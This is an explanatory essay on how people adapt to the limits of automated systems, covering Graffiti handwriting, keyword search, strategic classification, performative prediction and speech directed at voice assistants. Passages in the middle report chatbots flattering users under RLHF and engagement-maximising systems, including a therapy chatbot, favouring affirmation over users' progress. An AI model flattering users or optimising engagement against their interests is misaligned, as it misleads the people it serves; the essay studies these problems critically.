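# How people change their behaviour to suit the limits of AI systems

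## What it means to adapt to a machine's limits

People often change their behaviour to suit automated systems, and did so long before chatbots. They speak slowly to a voice assistant, reword a request to a chatbot, or lay out a CV so that screening software can read it. Adaptation here means any change in what a person says, writes or does because of what they think an automated system can handle. That belief may be mistaken, and the change may be almost effortless or very burdensome.

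### Graffiti and the keyword

The Palm organiser of the 1990s, a pocket computer with a stylus and no keyboard, is an unusually clear example. Apple's earlier Newton had tried to read its owner's ordinary handwriting, but did it so badly that a comic strip mocked it. According to O'Reilly's *Typing Without a Keyboard*, Palm's designers decided to train the user instead of the device. They supplied an alphabet called Graffiti, in which each letter is a single stroke. The Computer History Museum's *Simplified alphabet for “Palm Graffiti”* describes it as a gamble that people would learn a new way to write in return for better accuracy.

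Software that reads ordinary printing has to work out when a letter is finished, because an "l" turns into a "t" if the writer adds a cross-bar. Writing each letter in a single stroke removes this difficulty, since the letter ends when the pen lifts, but the user has to learn some odd shapes. MacKenzie and Zhang (1997), in *The Immediate Usability of Graffiti*, tested how easily people learned them. They counted 21 of the 26 strokes as matching a capital or small Roman letter. Then they gave 25 university staff and students, none of whom had used a pen computer, one minute with a chart of the alphabet. The volunteers wrote with 86% accuracy at first and 97% after five minutes' practice, and were still at 97% a week later with no practice in between. A few letters stayed awkward, such as V, which volunteers got right only 36% of the time at first, 92% after practice and 81% a week later. They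 wrote only the alphabet, in order, so the test doesn't show how well they would have written a hurried note.

Web search produced a similar habit on a far larger scale. Pang and Kumar (2011), in *Search in the Lost Sense of “Query”*, gave the example of someone typing "banana calories" to find out how many calories a banana contains. They suggested that people had learned to phrase queries in forms that suit a search engine, since shorter queries fetch more results. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) gives much the same explanation, and cites an older analysis of some 15 million queries to Microsoft's MSN search, in which the average length was 2.4 words.

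Adapting to a machine's limits is probably only part of the reason people type keywords into search engines. White, Richardson and Yih (2015), in *Questions vs. Queries in Informational Search Tasks*, took 103 information needs from a search engine's logs and paid online workers to phrase each one both as keywords and as a question. Judges found that the two phrasings worked equally well on two commercial engines. Yet in the logs, people who wanted a particular answer still typed keywords about 70% of the time. Keywords were shorter, averaging 3.8 words against 7.4 for a question. Some of what looks like adaptation may therefore be a way to save typing, or a habit that remains after the original limit has gone. It is also puzzling that some people moved towards questions. In Yahoo's logs for 2010, Pang and Kumar found a small but steady rise in the share of people who reached the same pages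 by asking full questions, even though those people had to click further down the list of results.

AI search, in which a language model reads the request and composes an answer, has since made queries longer, though the reported increase varies by source. Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, reports for Google that the average query in its AI Mode is three times as long as a traditional one. Google also says, in a passage quoted by CMSWire, that people have stopped worrying about the right way to phrase a question. However, Google is promoting the product, and AI Mode queries may be longer because people bring it harder questions.

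The change is smaller in ordinary search. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads data shows query length shift post-AI Mode* found that queries of one or two words fell from 42% to 24% of advertising impressions between January 2025 and August 2026. Most of the difference went to queries of three or four words, which are still too short to be conversational. RealityMine's *AI-powered search* reports that the average US search grew by two characters, from 24 to 26.

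Some people don't write more even when the software invites them to. On a job-search service, *A Unified Structured Query Understanding Framework for Industrial Semantic Search* (2026) found a median query length of two words in both the classical search and a newer one that interprets meaning. The two differed mainly in their longest queries. Among paying members, the longest 1% started at 18 words in the newer search and 11 in the older one. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) examined a month of queries to a natural-language search box on a marketplace where people shop by make and model. The median was three words, and most of the very short queries named only a make or a model. A person who types only a model's name may have nothing to add.

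None of these figures comes from following the same people with the same needs over time, so they can't show how much of the lengthening comes from people dropping an old adaptation. Another finding suggests that software now does some of the compressing that people used to do. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that nearly 80% of the prompts it studied (the instructions people type or speak to a generative AI model) were longer than 20 terms, while almost all the web queries that the language models then wrote had fewer than 10 to 15.

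### Compensation, strategy, learning and imitation

Several different things can look like the same behaviour from outside. One is compensation, which is adaptation that makes up for a fault in the system so that the task still succeeds. For example, a caller compensates by spelling out a surname because automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns speech into text, keeps getting it wrong.

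Learning to use a tool also takes effort, but that effort doesn't compensate for a fault in the tool. Whether someone is learning or compensating depends on what the tool is supposed to do. A Newton owner who printed with painful care was compensating, because Apple had offered a machine that read handwriting. A Palm owner practising Graffiti made similar stylus movements, but Palm had never promised to read ordinary handwriting, so it's more natural to say that the owner was learning to use an organiser.

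People who behave strategically are instead trying to get a better decision or better outputs in future. A job applicant copies phrases from the advertisement into her CV because she expects software to score it. A listener skips a song he quite likes so that a music service won't play him too many similar ones. He is exploiting implicit feedback, which a system infers from behaviour such as clicks, listening time or rephrased requests, rather than from ratings that users give on purpose. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of such behaviour.

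Someone who reads chatbot prose all day might start to write like it without noticing. This unconscious imitation falls outside adaptation as defined above, because no belief about the machine's limits causes it. It still matters to researchers because, in a sample of text, it can be hard to distinguish from a deliberate attempt to suit a machine.

All of the deliberate kinds of adaptation depend on a belief about the system, and beliefs can become outdated. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for designing AI agents, gives the example of a user who comes to expect an agent to remember preferences that it can't reliably keep. This user has adapted to a mistaken idea of what the agent can do.

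### Changing the request and changing the wish

In all the cases so far, the person still wants what they wanted before. The banana eater gets the calories and the caller gets through. A person can also stop wanting the thing, and the standard account of this comes from philosophy. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1983, starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, and he used the idea to criticise utilitarian theory, which judges social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. The fox loses nothing by that measure if someone keeps him from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. But he only stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

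Elster contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which a person sees the limits on their options and chooses to cultivate wants that fit. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks the contrast is right but that Elster never defines it precisely. He argues that being unconscious can't be what makes the fox's change bad, because most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for dinner. He proposes instead that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person necessarily can't be aware of the true explanation for their preference and so hasn't decided on that preference for themselves.

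Applied to machines, the distinction separates people who look identical in a usage log. Suppose two people stop asking a voice assistant for Czech opera because it never recognises the composers' names. One knows why they stopped and plays the records by hand, while the other has come to think that opera is a bother and the assistant's playlists are rather good. The failed requests stop in both cases, and the second person might even give the assistant a five-star rating.

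### Faults of ability and faults of aim

People compensate for two kinds of fault in AI systems, and each calls for a different remedy. One is a missing ability, as when speech recognition software gets a surname wrong. The software is meant to produce the right name but can't, and training it better on more names would help. Users can usually spot this kind of failure because the wrong name appears on the screen.

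Misalignment means that a system pursues or rewards something other than what its users or designers want. Flattery by chatbots is a familiar example, and a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can encourage it. Developers ask people to compare or rate a model's outputs, estimate from those judgements what people prefer, and train the model to produce it. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the training will favour answers that tell them so.

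There is some evidence that many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot. In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

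Users can also compensate for flattery, for example by asking for the strongest objections to a plan or by presenting the plan as a stranger's. But they have to suspect flattery first, even though nothing on the screen looks wrong, and a more capable model could flatter more convincingly.

### Three writers on the general worry

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner defined "reverse adaptation" as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He took it as well known that people adapt to the pace and discipline of the organisations they work in. He was more concerned that standards suited to machinery, such as speed and efficiency, spread to the rest of life. His example is speed-reading, which treats a book as information to be taken in quickly and does not value stopping to think. This is close to Elster's subject, though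 Winner was writing about whole societies and based his argument on interpretation, without measurements.

In *Agents of Alienation*, an essay from the years of the Newton, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that people make themselves dumb in order to make software look smart. In his account, they defer to a program because someone has described it as intelligent, begin to think of it as a person, and end up keeping to the categories it can represent. He pointed to Newton owners contorting themselves to take simple notes. He also argued that a machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone, either because the machine had got smarter or because the judge had got stupider. His evidence is anecdotal and falls well short of supporting his claim that this happens with all "agents". His remark that agents "confuse the feedback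 that leads to good design" is more modest and easier to test.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) argued in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* that people have been "enveloping" the world for decades, shaping surroundings to suit what machines can do. The term comes from robotics, where an envelope is the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher works because its makers built a box around it that suits its simple abilities, and Floridi thought driverless vehicles were improving largely because the places they drove through suited them better. He saw a risk that people would end up adjusting to the technology because nothing else worked. Still, he thought an adjustment could be tolerable if little depended on it or if it was a stopgap until a better design arrived. *AI and the path to envelopment* goes further and recommends envelopes as a safety measure, so that people can benefit from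 opaque systems while keeping them where they can't hurt anyone.

### The case for adapting

People have always adapted to useful tools. Jeff Hawkins, who developed the Graffiti alphabet, modelled it on touch-typing, which is unnatural and takes practice, but which few typists find humiliating. Test results support him. MacKenzie and Zhang's volunteers reached 97% accuracy after five minutes' practice, whereas people printing normally for Microsoft's recogniser, in an earlier test with a different task, stayed at about 92% through a 20-minute session. According to O'Reilly's guide, some Palm owners grumbled at first, but for most of them the alphabet became second nature after a day or so.

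Lanier's complaint doesn't fit this case very well. Palm owners knew what they were doing and why, and nobody had to think the organiser was clever. They learned the skill once and kept it. Adaptation is harder to defend when users must repeat the effort with every request, or when they can't tell what the system is getting wrong.

### What would count as evidence

Whether adaptation does harm in a given case turns largely on three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

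Adaptation can hide a system's faults. A success rate usually counts exchanges after the user has already adjusted, so the 97% figure for Graffiti doesn't show that users had to practise to reach it. To find the faults, a researcher has to test the same system on the same people's unadjusted requests and compare the success rates. If the fault is misalignment and success is measured by whether users were pleased, that comparison isn't enough. Someone also has to check the outputs against a standard that doesn't depend on users' approval.

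Averages do little to show who makes the effort to adapt, because people vary widely. After one minute's study, the accuracy of individual Graffiti users ranged from about 65% to 99%, though all of them used computers regularly. Finding out who makes the effort requires measuring time spent, repeated attempts and abandoned tasks for each group, especially people whom a system serves badly, such as dialect speakers using voice assistants. It also requires including people who gave up. They disappear from usage logs, and this creates a selection effect, since the people who remain differ systematically from those who left.

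Adapted behaviour may distort the data on which developers train later systems. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to expect a loop in which people's feedback changes a model, the changed model alters how people behave, and their new behaviour changes the model again, but it does not measure how strong the loop is. In the marketplace study, people who wrote sample requests for the researchers averaged 14.3 words, while live users of the search box averaged 4.8, so models trained on the two sets would learn very different versions of a normal request. It isn't obvious which set is the natural one. To show damage, researchers would have to establish that adapted inputs went into training and that the resulting model does worse with people who speak or write in their ordinary way than a model trained on unadapted material.

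## Models of people who respond to a system

Economists and computer scientists have modelled mathematically what should happen when people adjust to an automated rule and its designer knows they will. These models show what follows if people behave in a certain way, not how they really behave, but they can help identify which measurements would mislead.

### A published rule and people who game it

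*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the example of a school choosing among applicants. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so the number of books at home should help predict which applicants will do well. But books are cheap, and parents who know the school counts them can buy books that nobody reads. The count then loses much of its value as a predictor.

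The paper turns this into a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change the applicant's features before submitting them, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection is worth −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and does so only if the change costs less than 2. Jury does well when its decision is the correct one for the applicant's original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds.

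Jury can sometimes classify everyone correctly. In an invented version of the school case, suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books deserve a place, that a place is worth 2 to their parents, and that each extra book costs the parents 0.04. Parents will then buy up to 49 books to get a place, because 50 would cost as much as the place is worth. A cut-off of 100 would let in every family that started with 51 or more. If the cut-off is 149, a family with 100 books will buy the 49 it needs, but a family with 99 won't buy 50, so the school admits exactly the children who deserve a place.

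Hardt and colleagues prove something similar for a class of costs, roughly those where the cost of a position doesn't depend on how a person reached it. For these, an efficient algorithm can get as close as the designer likes to the best possible score. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no fast method can reliably find even a local optimum, unless two classes of problem, P and PLS, are the same.

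In this model, adaptation is a nuisance, and the designer tries to infer people's original features despite it. A person who slows down for a voice assistant is being more cooperative, since both the speaker and the designer want the software to get the words right. But in both cases people put effort into changing their input to something the system will accept, and the designer's score doesn't count that effort.

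### What qualified people pay

With the cut-off at 149, the school gets every decision right. Yet families with between 100 and 148 books, whose children deserved places all along, now have to buy books they don't need. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden. It is the least that a qualified person would have to spend to gain acceptance, averaged over all qualified people:

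B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ], with the minimum taken over every x′ for which f(x′) = 1

Here x is the person's original features, x′ the changed features, c the cost of the change and f the rule, and y = 1 means the person is qualified. The measure includes the cost of being accepted even for people who decide the change is not worth making. It therefore doesn't need the assumption that everyone responds sensibly, which Milli and colleagues think is a strong one.

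If nobody games the rule, the most accurate policy is to accept anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. When people do game it, the institution can gain accuracy by raising its threshold, up to a point. Milli and colleagues' main result is that any rule that is more accurate than the original one, once people have responded, also has a higher social burden. They assume that looking more qualified takes more money or effort, and that looking less qualified takes none. Earlier work had mostly considered the two extremes of ignoring gaming or raising the threshold as far as accuracy justified. Milli and colleagues think that the right choice often lies in between. A university might drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if it does little to improve admissions decisions.

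The burden can fall unequally in two ways. First, one group's features may make its qualified members look worse. Suppose an employer's software treats grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness. Careful non-native speakers also make such errors, so they start further from the bar than equally qualified native speakers. Second, two groups may have identical features, but changing them may be more burdensome for one group. If every change is κ times as burdensome for group b as for group a, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times group a's burden. With κ = 2, group b's burden is double group a's, and the gap widens as the bar rises.

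Milli and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, which is the first kind of disadvantage. The gap in burden grew as the researchers raised the score needed for a loan. The scores are real, but the researchers did not measure the cost of raising one. They assumed that each point costs the same and tried several values for that cost. Their calculation therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

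*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves that subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can leave some people in both groups worse off and nobody better off. This can happen because the institution may change its rule when gaming becomes cheaper.

### When the data depends on the model

Developers often retrain a model on newer data, and that data reflects how people responded to the previous version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for this. A prediction is performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case. The general framework specifies only what data results, not what people want or how hard it is for them to change.

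Let θ stand for a model, Z for a single case, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss, a number that says how badly the model does on that case. D(φ) is the distribution of cases that arises when some model φ is in use. The average loss of model θ on the data that φ brings about is

DPR(φ, θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(φ)

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). Two definitions follow:

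- A model θ* is performatively optimal if DPR(θ*, θ*) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for every θ.
- A model θ* is performatively stable if DPR(θ*, θ*) ≤ DPR(θ*, θ) for every θ.

A model is optimal if deploying a different one, and letting people respond to it, would not give better results. It is stable if no other model would do better on the data people produce in response to the current one. A developer who compares models on existing logs is checking only for stability, because the logs come from the model already in use.

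Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin whose bias shifts towards the model's forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The model forecasts ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

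When μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average loss is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A model can therefore achieve a lower performative risk by making people more predictable, even if it describes them less accurately.

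Retraining finds the stable model in this example. Starting from θ = 0, successive rounds give 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens generally if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shifts when the model changes, γ how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β how fast the slope of the loss can change. Stable and optimal models are also close together when people respond only weakly. Without such conditions, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1.

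People may well respond strongly to widely used systems. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can cope with strong responses if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality, f\*, and partly on the platform's current prediction, f, since the platform promotes videos it expects people to watch. If average watch time is αf\* + βf and the developer adds a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, the next model is (αf\* + βf)/(1 + δ). Repeated retraining converges to a multiple of f\* whenever |β| is less than 1 + δ. With a large enough penalty, the model ranks videos by quality even if the platform's influence on watch time is much stronger than the effect of quality.

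This is reassuring about runaway feedback, but it may not apply to users who adapt their speech. The basic result assumes that every kind of input keeps appearing in the data, and that the model is flexible enough to fit each kind separately. The first assumption fails if speakers of a dialect stop using it with the software. The second fails if the model can only improve on one accent by getting worse at another.

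The original framework also assumes that deploying the same model always leads to the same data. This assumption fails when habits outlast the limits that caused them, as when people keep typing keywords into a search engine that no longer needs them.

### Two speech recognisers: a worked example

An invented example illustrates both burden and stability. Dialect speakers make 20% of the requests to a voice assistant, and the developer must choose between two speech recognition models. Model A errs on 5% of requests in standard speech and 30% of those in dialect. Model B errs on 6% of each.

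Suppose that A is in use and dialect speakers restate 90% of their requests in standard speech. This is code-switching, or changing from one language or dialect to another to suit the listener. Only 2% of the requests in A's log are then in dialect, and its logged error is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 5.5%. Nobody has a reason to switch when using model B, and its logged error is 6%, so A appears better. If nobody switched, A would err on 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of requests, and B would still err on 6%.

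| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on standard speech | 5% | 6% |
| Error on dialect | 30% | 6% |
| Error on unadapted speech | 10% | 6% |
| Error in the model's own log | 5.5% | 6% |
| Requests that the user had to restate | 18% | 0% |

More generally, if dialect speakers restate a share s of their requests, A's logged error is 10% − 5% × s. When they restate more than 80% of their requests, A's logged error falls below B's 6%, so A looks better than B because people are working around its fault.

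The log leaves out the effort of switching. Let k be the effort of one switch as a fraction of the effort lost to one error. Dialect speakers switch on 18% of all requests, so the total effort lost per request, measured in errors, is 0.055 + 0.18k for model A and 0.06 for model B. Model B is better if k is more than about 0.028. If an error wastes a minute, B is better when a switch takes more than about 1.7 seconds.

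Each switch might still be worthwhile. Restating a request cuts the chance of an error from 30% to 5%, so it is worth the effort for any k below 0.25, or 15 seconds on the same scale. When k is between 1.7 and 15 seconds, a dialect speaker who has to use A is right to switch, even though B would have been the better model overall. Dialect speakers also make all the effort of switching and still get more errors from A than they would from B (7.5% instead of 6%), while standard speakers get fewer (5% instead of 6%).

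Retraining on fresh logs doesn't help here. On A's log, A errs on 5.5% of requests and B would err on 6%, so A is performatively stable. B is also stable, since A would err on 10% of the requests in B's log. A has the lower performative risk of the two, which makes it performatively optimal. Since A is the best model by the chosen measure, the fault lies in the loss, which counts errors but leaves out users' effort.

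Adding effort to the loss makes B optimal if k is above 0.028, but A remains stable even then. This is because A's log includes the switches that A caused, and scoring B on that log would count them against B too. To avoid this, the developer would have to try B on real users or test both models on unadapted speech. In the terms used earlier, A's trouble with dialect is a missing ability, while a selection process that rewards A for its users' effort is misaligned.

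The numbers are made up, and the assumption that a dialect speaker's restated request works as well as a standard speaker's ordinary one makes A look better. Experiments and field studies are needed to find out whether people really switch this often and what burden it puts on them.

### Steering a system that maximises engagement

In the models so far, the system moves first. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) reverses the order. Users commit to a way of responding, and an algorithm then does whatever maximises their engagement. The paper studies what it takes for users to get the algorithm to serve their interests.

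People's behaviour doesn't always reflect what they want. In Shirali's model, a deliberate part of the mind ("system 2") decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and an impulsive part ("system 1") decides for how long. For example, a person may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Once one of the singer's songs starts, the person listens for longer. The platform aims to increase listening time, so it has a reason to recommend the singer.

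The listener can resist by refusing the singer's songs when they come up. This teaches the algorithm what sort of session it is, but the listener loses whatever enjoyment the refused song would have given. Call the reward from the tempting item r(a) and the reward from the better item r(b), and let γ be the weight that the listener gives to the next step compared with the present one. Accepting the tempting item every time is worth r(a)/(1 − γ). Refusing once and then getting the better item from then on is worth γr(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is the better plan only if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali expresses this as a horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that the user takes into account:

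1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer is worth 8, the listener needs a horizon of more than 5 steps to refuse the singer, and if the singer is worth 9, more than 10 steps. The closer the two values are, the longer the horizon must be. Users with enough foresight lose out for only a fixed number of steps, while the others go along with the algorithm's objective and their losses keep growing.

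This threshold applies when other users' tastes lead the algorithm to offer the tempting item. If enough users want calm music, the algorithm's best choice is to offer it from the start, and none of them has to sacrifice anything. The burden therefore falls on people whose wishes are unusual on the platform.

The platform can lower the threshold by adding a button for showing disinterest, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. The button works because the listener can use it to inform the algorithm and still enjoy some of the singer's songs, instead of having to refuse them all. With the rewards above, if calm music holds attention for half as long as the singer and pressing the button reduces the listener's reward by 1, the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Shirali also suggests changing what the platform maximises, which would deal with the cause.

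The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode leads to longer conversations but slower progress. The fault here is in the system's objective, and short-sighted users hide it by accepting the tempting item every time. People who really prefer that item do the same, so a record of what each person accepted doesn't distinguish the two groups.

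Shirali measures burden by how far ahead users must look, whereas Milli and colleagues measure it as a cost, so the two can't be added together. Shirali's model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. It contains no data on real people, although other studies, including an experiment with a music player, have found people deliberately steering algorithms.

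### When people misjudge the rule

Strategic classification usually assumes that people know the rule used to classify them. Many real rules are secret, so applicants have to guess them from what happened to people they know. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a lender that designs its rule to withstand gaming but doesn't publish it. They define the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the actual rule.

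One simulation used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper to model applicants who learn from a sample of earlier decisions. The price of opacity, meaning the extra error caused by keeping the lender's rule secret, was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few decisions, and still about 4 points after 4,096. Small mistakes about the rule matter a great deal because people who adapt do no more than they think they must. They end up close to the cutoff, where a slightly wrong guess can leave them on the wrong side. When applicants had little information, the lender wrongly rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a published rule.

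The researchers also traced individual cases through Prosper's social network. One simulated applicant changed her details because most of her contacts had failed to get a loan, though she would have got one anyway. Another would have got a loan with her true details but lost it by changing them. Both had adapted to a limit that didn't exist. The loan requests and friendships are real, but an algorithm generated the applicants' reactions, so the study shows how much harm wrong guesses could do, but not how people actually guess.

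Publishing the rule may not be enough. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 Americans a complete and truthful chart of the weight an admissions system gave each part of a college application. The participants had to advise a relative on how to divide ten hours of preparation among the parts. The first four hours spent on any part raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 points each, and any further hours by 1 point each.

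When two parts had similar weight, 21 of 27 people found the best division, but only 1 of 24 did when there were four parts with different weights. On average, those 24 gave the most important part about four hours too few, and 18 of them spent time on the least important part, where any time was wasted. The task took minutes and no real application depended on it, so actual applicants might take more care. Some people may also have judged the weights correctly but made arithmetic errors. Even so, the results fit poorly with a model in which everyone finds the best response.

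Ebrahimi and colleagues modelled the effects of such mistakes. Some people overshoot the bar or make an unnecessary effort, while others fall short or wrongly decide not to try. Clumsy gaming can hurt the institution too. If many of those who fall short are qualified, it would be better off with applicants who gamed the rule expertly. People also hold false beliefs about what AI assessors prefer, and a chart of the true weights would match those beliefs only if people had seen it and believed it.

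### When people leave

People can also stop using a system. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service that retrains on its remaining users. In each round, each group gains a fixed number of new users and keeps a fraction of its existing ones, which shrinks as the group's error rate rises. In the paper's main example, speech recognition, if the software does badly with a minority accent, some people with that accent stop using it, the next model is trained on less of their speech, and its errors on that accent increase.

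Such a spiral can begin even when a system works about equally well for everyone. In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and similarly high accuracy. By chance, one group became slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the other. After 500 rounds, almost no data came from the smaller group. This outcome depends on how readily people leave, which the researchers assumed. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) likewise assumes, in its model of speaker verification (software that recognises people by voice), that users stay if the software classifies them correctly.

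Users who leave can make a model look better than it is, as much as users who code-switch can. In the invented example, suppose that dialect speakers leave instead of restating anything. A's logged error falls below B's 6% once more than five in six of them have gone, and to 5% if they all go. The log would show neither the errors nor any effort by these speakers to adapt.

Some people never enter the data. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) studies people who decide whether to apply based on the rule that will screen them. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. In their example, everyone would repay, but the rule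 rejects the 90% of applicants who are of one type. The lender sees only the other 10% repay, so retraining makes the rule favour them even more. This happens even if nobody changes their behaviour.

Both groups of researchers propose training against a worst case. Valdrighi and colleagues put bounds on how rejected applicants might have turned out, and in a simulated lending market their method did nearly as well as one with access to every outcome. Hashimoto and colleagues give extra weight to the cases on which a model does worst, without needing to know who belongs to which group. In a test with paid online workers, this made minority users more satisfied with an autocomplete system. But the method can only give more weight to people who still appear in the data, and its guarantee weakens as the smallest group shrinks.

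## Laboratory studies of speech directed at machines

In the invented example of two speech recognisers, the better choice depended on how often people change their speech for a machine. Phoneticians have studied this change in the laboratory, and they call the way people speak to machines device-directed speech. It is often slower or more carefully articulated than ordinary talk.

### Keeping the words and the errors the same

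Someone talking to Alexa at home uses different words from someone talking to a friend, sits at a different distance from the microphone and is probably misunderstood more often. Any of these differences could change the speaker's voice. Experimenters therefore keep the sentences and the misunderstandings the same and change only the listener.

*Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments* (Cohn and Zellou, 2021) compared how 53 English speakers in a soundproof booth spoke to a human voice and to Alexa. Each participant read out a sentence such as "The word is bat" and heard a recorded reply, either from a woman who introduced herself as a research assistant or from the Alexa voice. Half the replies were correct, and half contained a staged error, such as "I think I heard bought or bat." The participant then repeated the sentence,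 and software measured its loudness, speed, pitch, pitch variation and vowel quality.

People spoke more slowly to Alexa than to the woman, and at a higher and more varied pitch. These differences were statistically reliable but tiny. Speed differed by a few hundredths of a syllable per second, whereas the recorded voices spoke at about 2.6 syllables per second. After a staged error, participants spoke more slowly, more loudly and at a higher pitch, and exaggerated some of the vowels the listener had supposedly confused. They did this equally for the woman and Alexa.

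People might also slow down because they are imitating the machine. The review *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) describes evidence that speakers drift towards a machine's speed and pitch. But imitation doesn't explain Cohn and Zellou's result. Their Alexa voice spoke at about the same speed as the woman's and was lower and less varied in pitch, so participants who imitated Alexa would have lowered their pitch.

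### Adults and children

Two theories predict different results in these experiments. In one, people automatically treat a talking machine as a social being, and so speak to it much as they would to a person. In the other, people develop a routine for talking to machines, based on experience and on what they expect machines to understand. Children are a useful test because they readily treat objects as people, but speech recognition software understands them less well than it understands adults.

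*Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) compared 68 adults, mostly of college age, with 49 children aged 7 to 12. All were native English speakers from California. Over Zoom, each participant read 24 short sentences to a human experimenter and 24 to an Amazon Echo smart speaker, repeating each sentence after the listener replied. Both listeners followed the same script, which included staged mishearings of four of the 24 sentences. The Echo played its lines with five-second gaps for the answers, so all its errors were scripted.

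Adults and children both took longer to say their sentences when talking to the Echo, and both raised their pitch. On the usual reading of the statistical model, sentences took about 10% longer (roughly 13% for adults and 8% for children), which adds about 0.15 seconds to a 1.5-second sentence. Pitch rose by about a quarter of a semitone (the step between neighbouring piano keys) for children and by much less for adults. Children raised their pitch even more after the Echo misheard them.

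These results fit the routine theory better. About half of each age group thought Alexa was at least a little like a real person, but they made much the same overall adjustment as those who didn't. Cohn and colleagues think children make more effort with their pitch because they are used to machines misunderstanding them. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how often machines had misunderstood each child. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since the paper cites a study of German children aged 5 and 6 who raised their pitch and loudness more for an apparent human than for a voice assistant.

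Zoom evened out the volume, so the researchers couldn't measure loudness. Video calls may also make people speak more carefully to everyone. *When AVSR Meets Video Conferencing* (2026) cites an analysis of real Zoom meetings in which people paused more often, lengthened their vowels and raised their pitch. If participants were already doing this for the experimenter, the study may understate how differently they talk to a device.

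### A standing manner for machines

In the same study, people took only about 4% longer to say a sentence when repeating it after an error, whether they were talking to the Echo or to a person. Overall, they spoke more slowly to the Echo than to a person, and that difference was more than twice as large. People seem to have slowed down mainly because they were talking to a machine, rather than in response to its errors.

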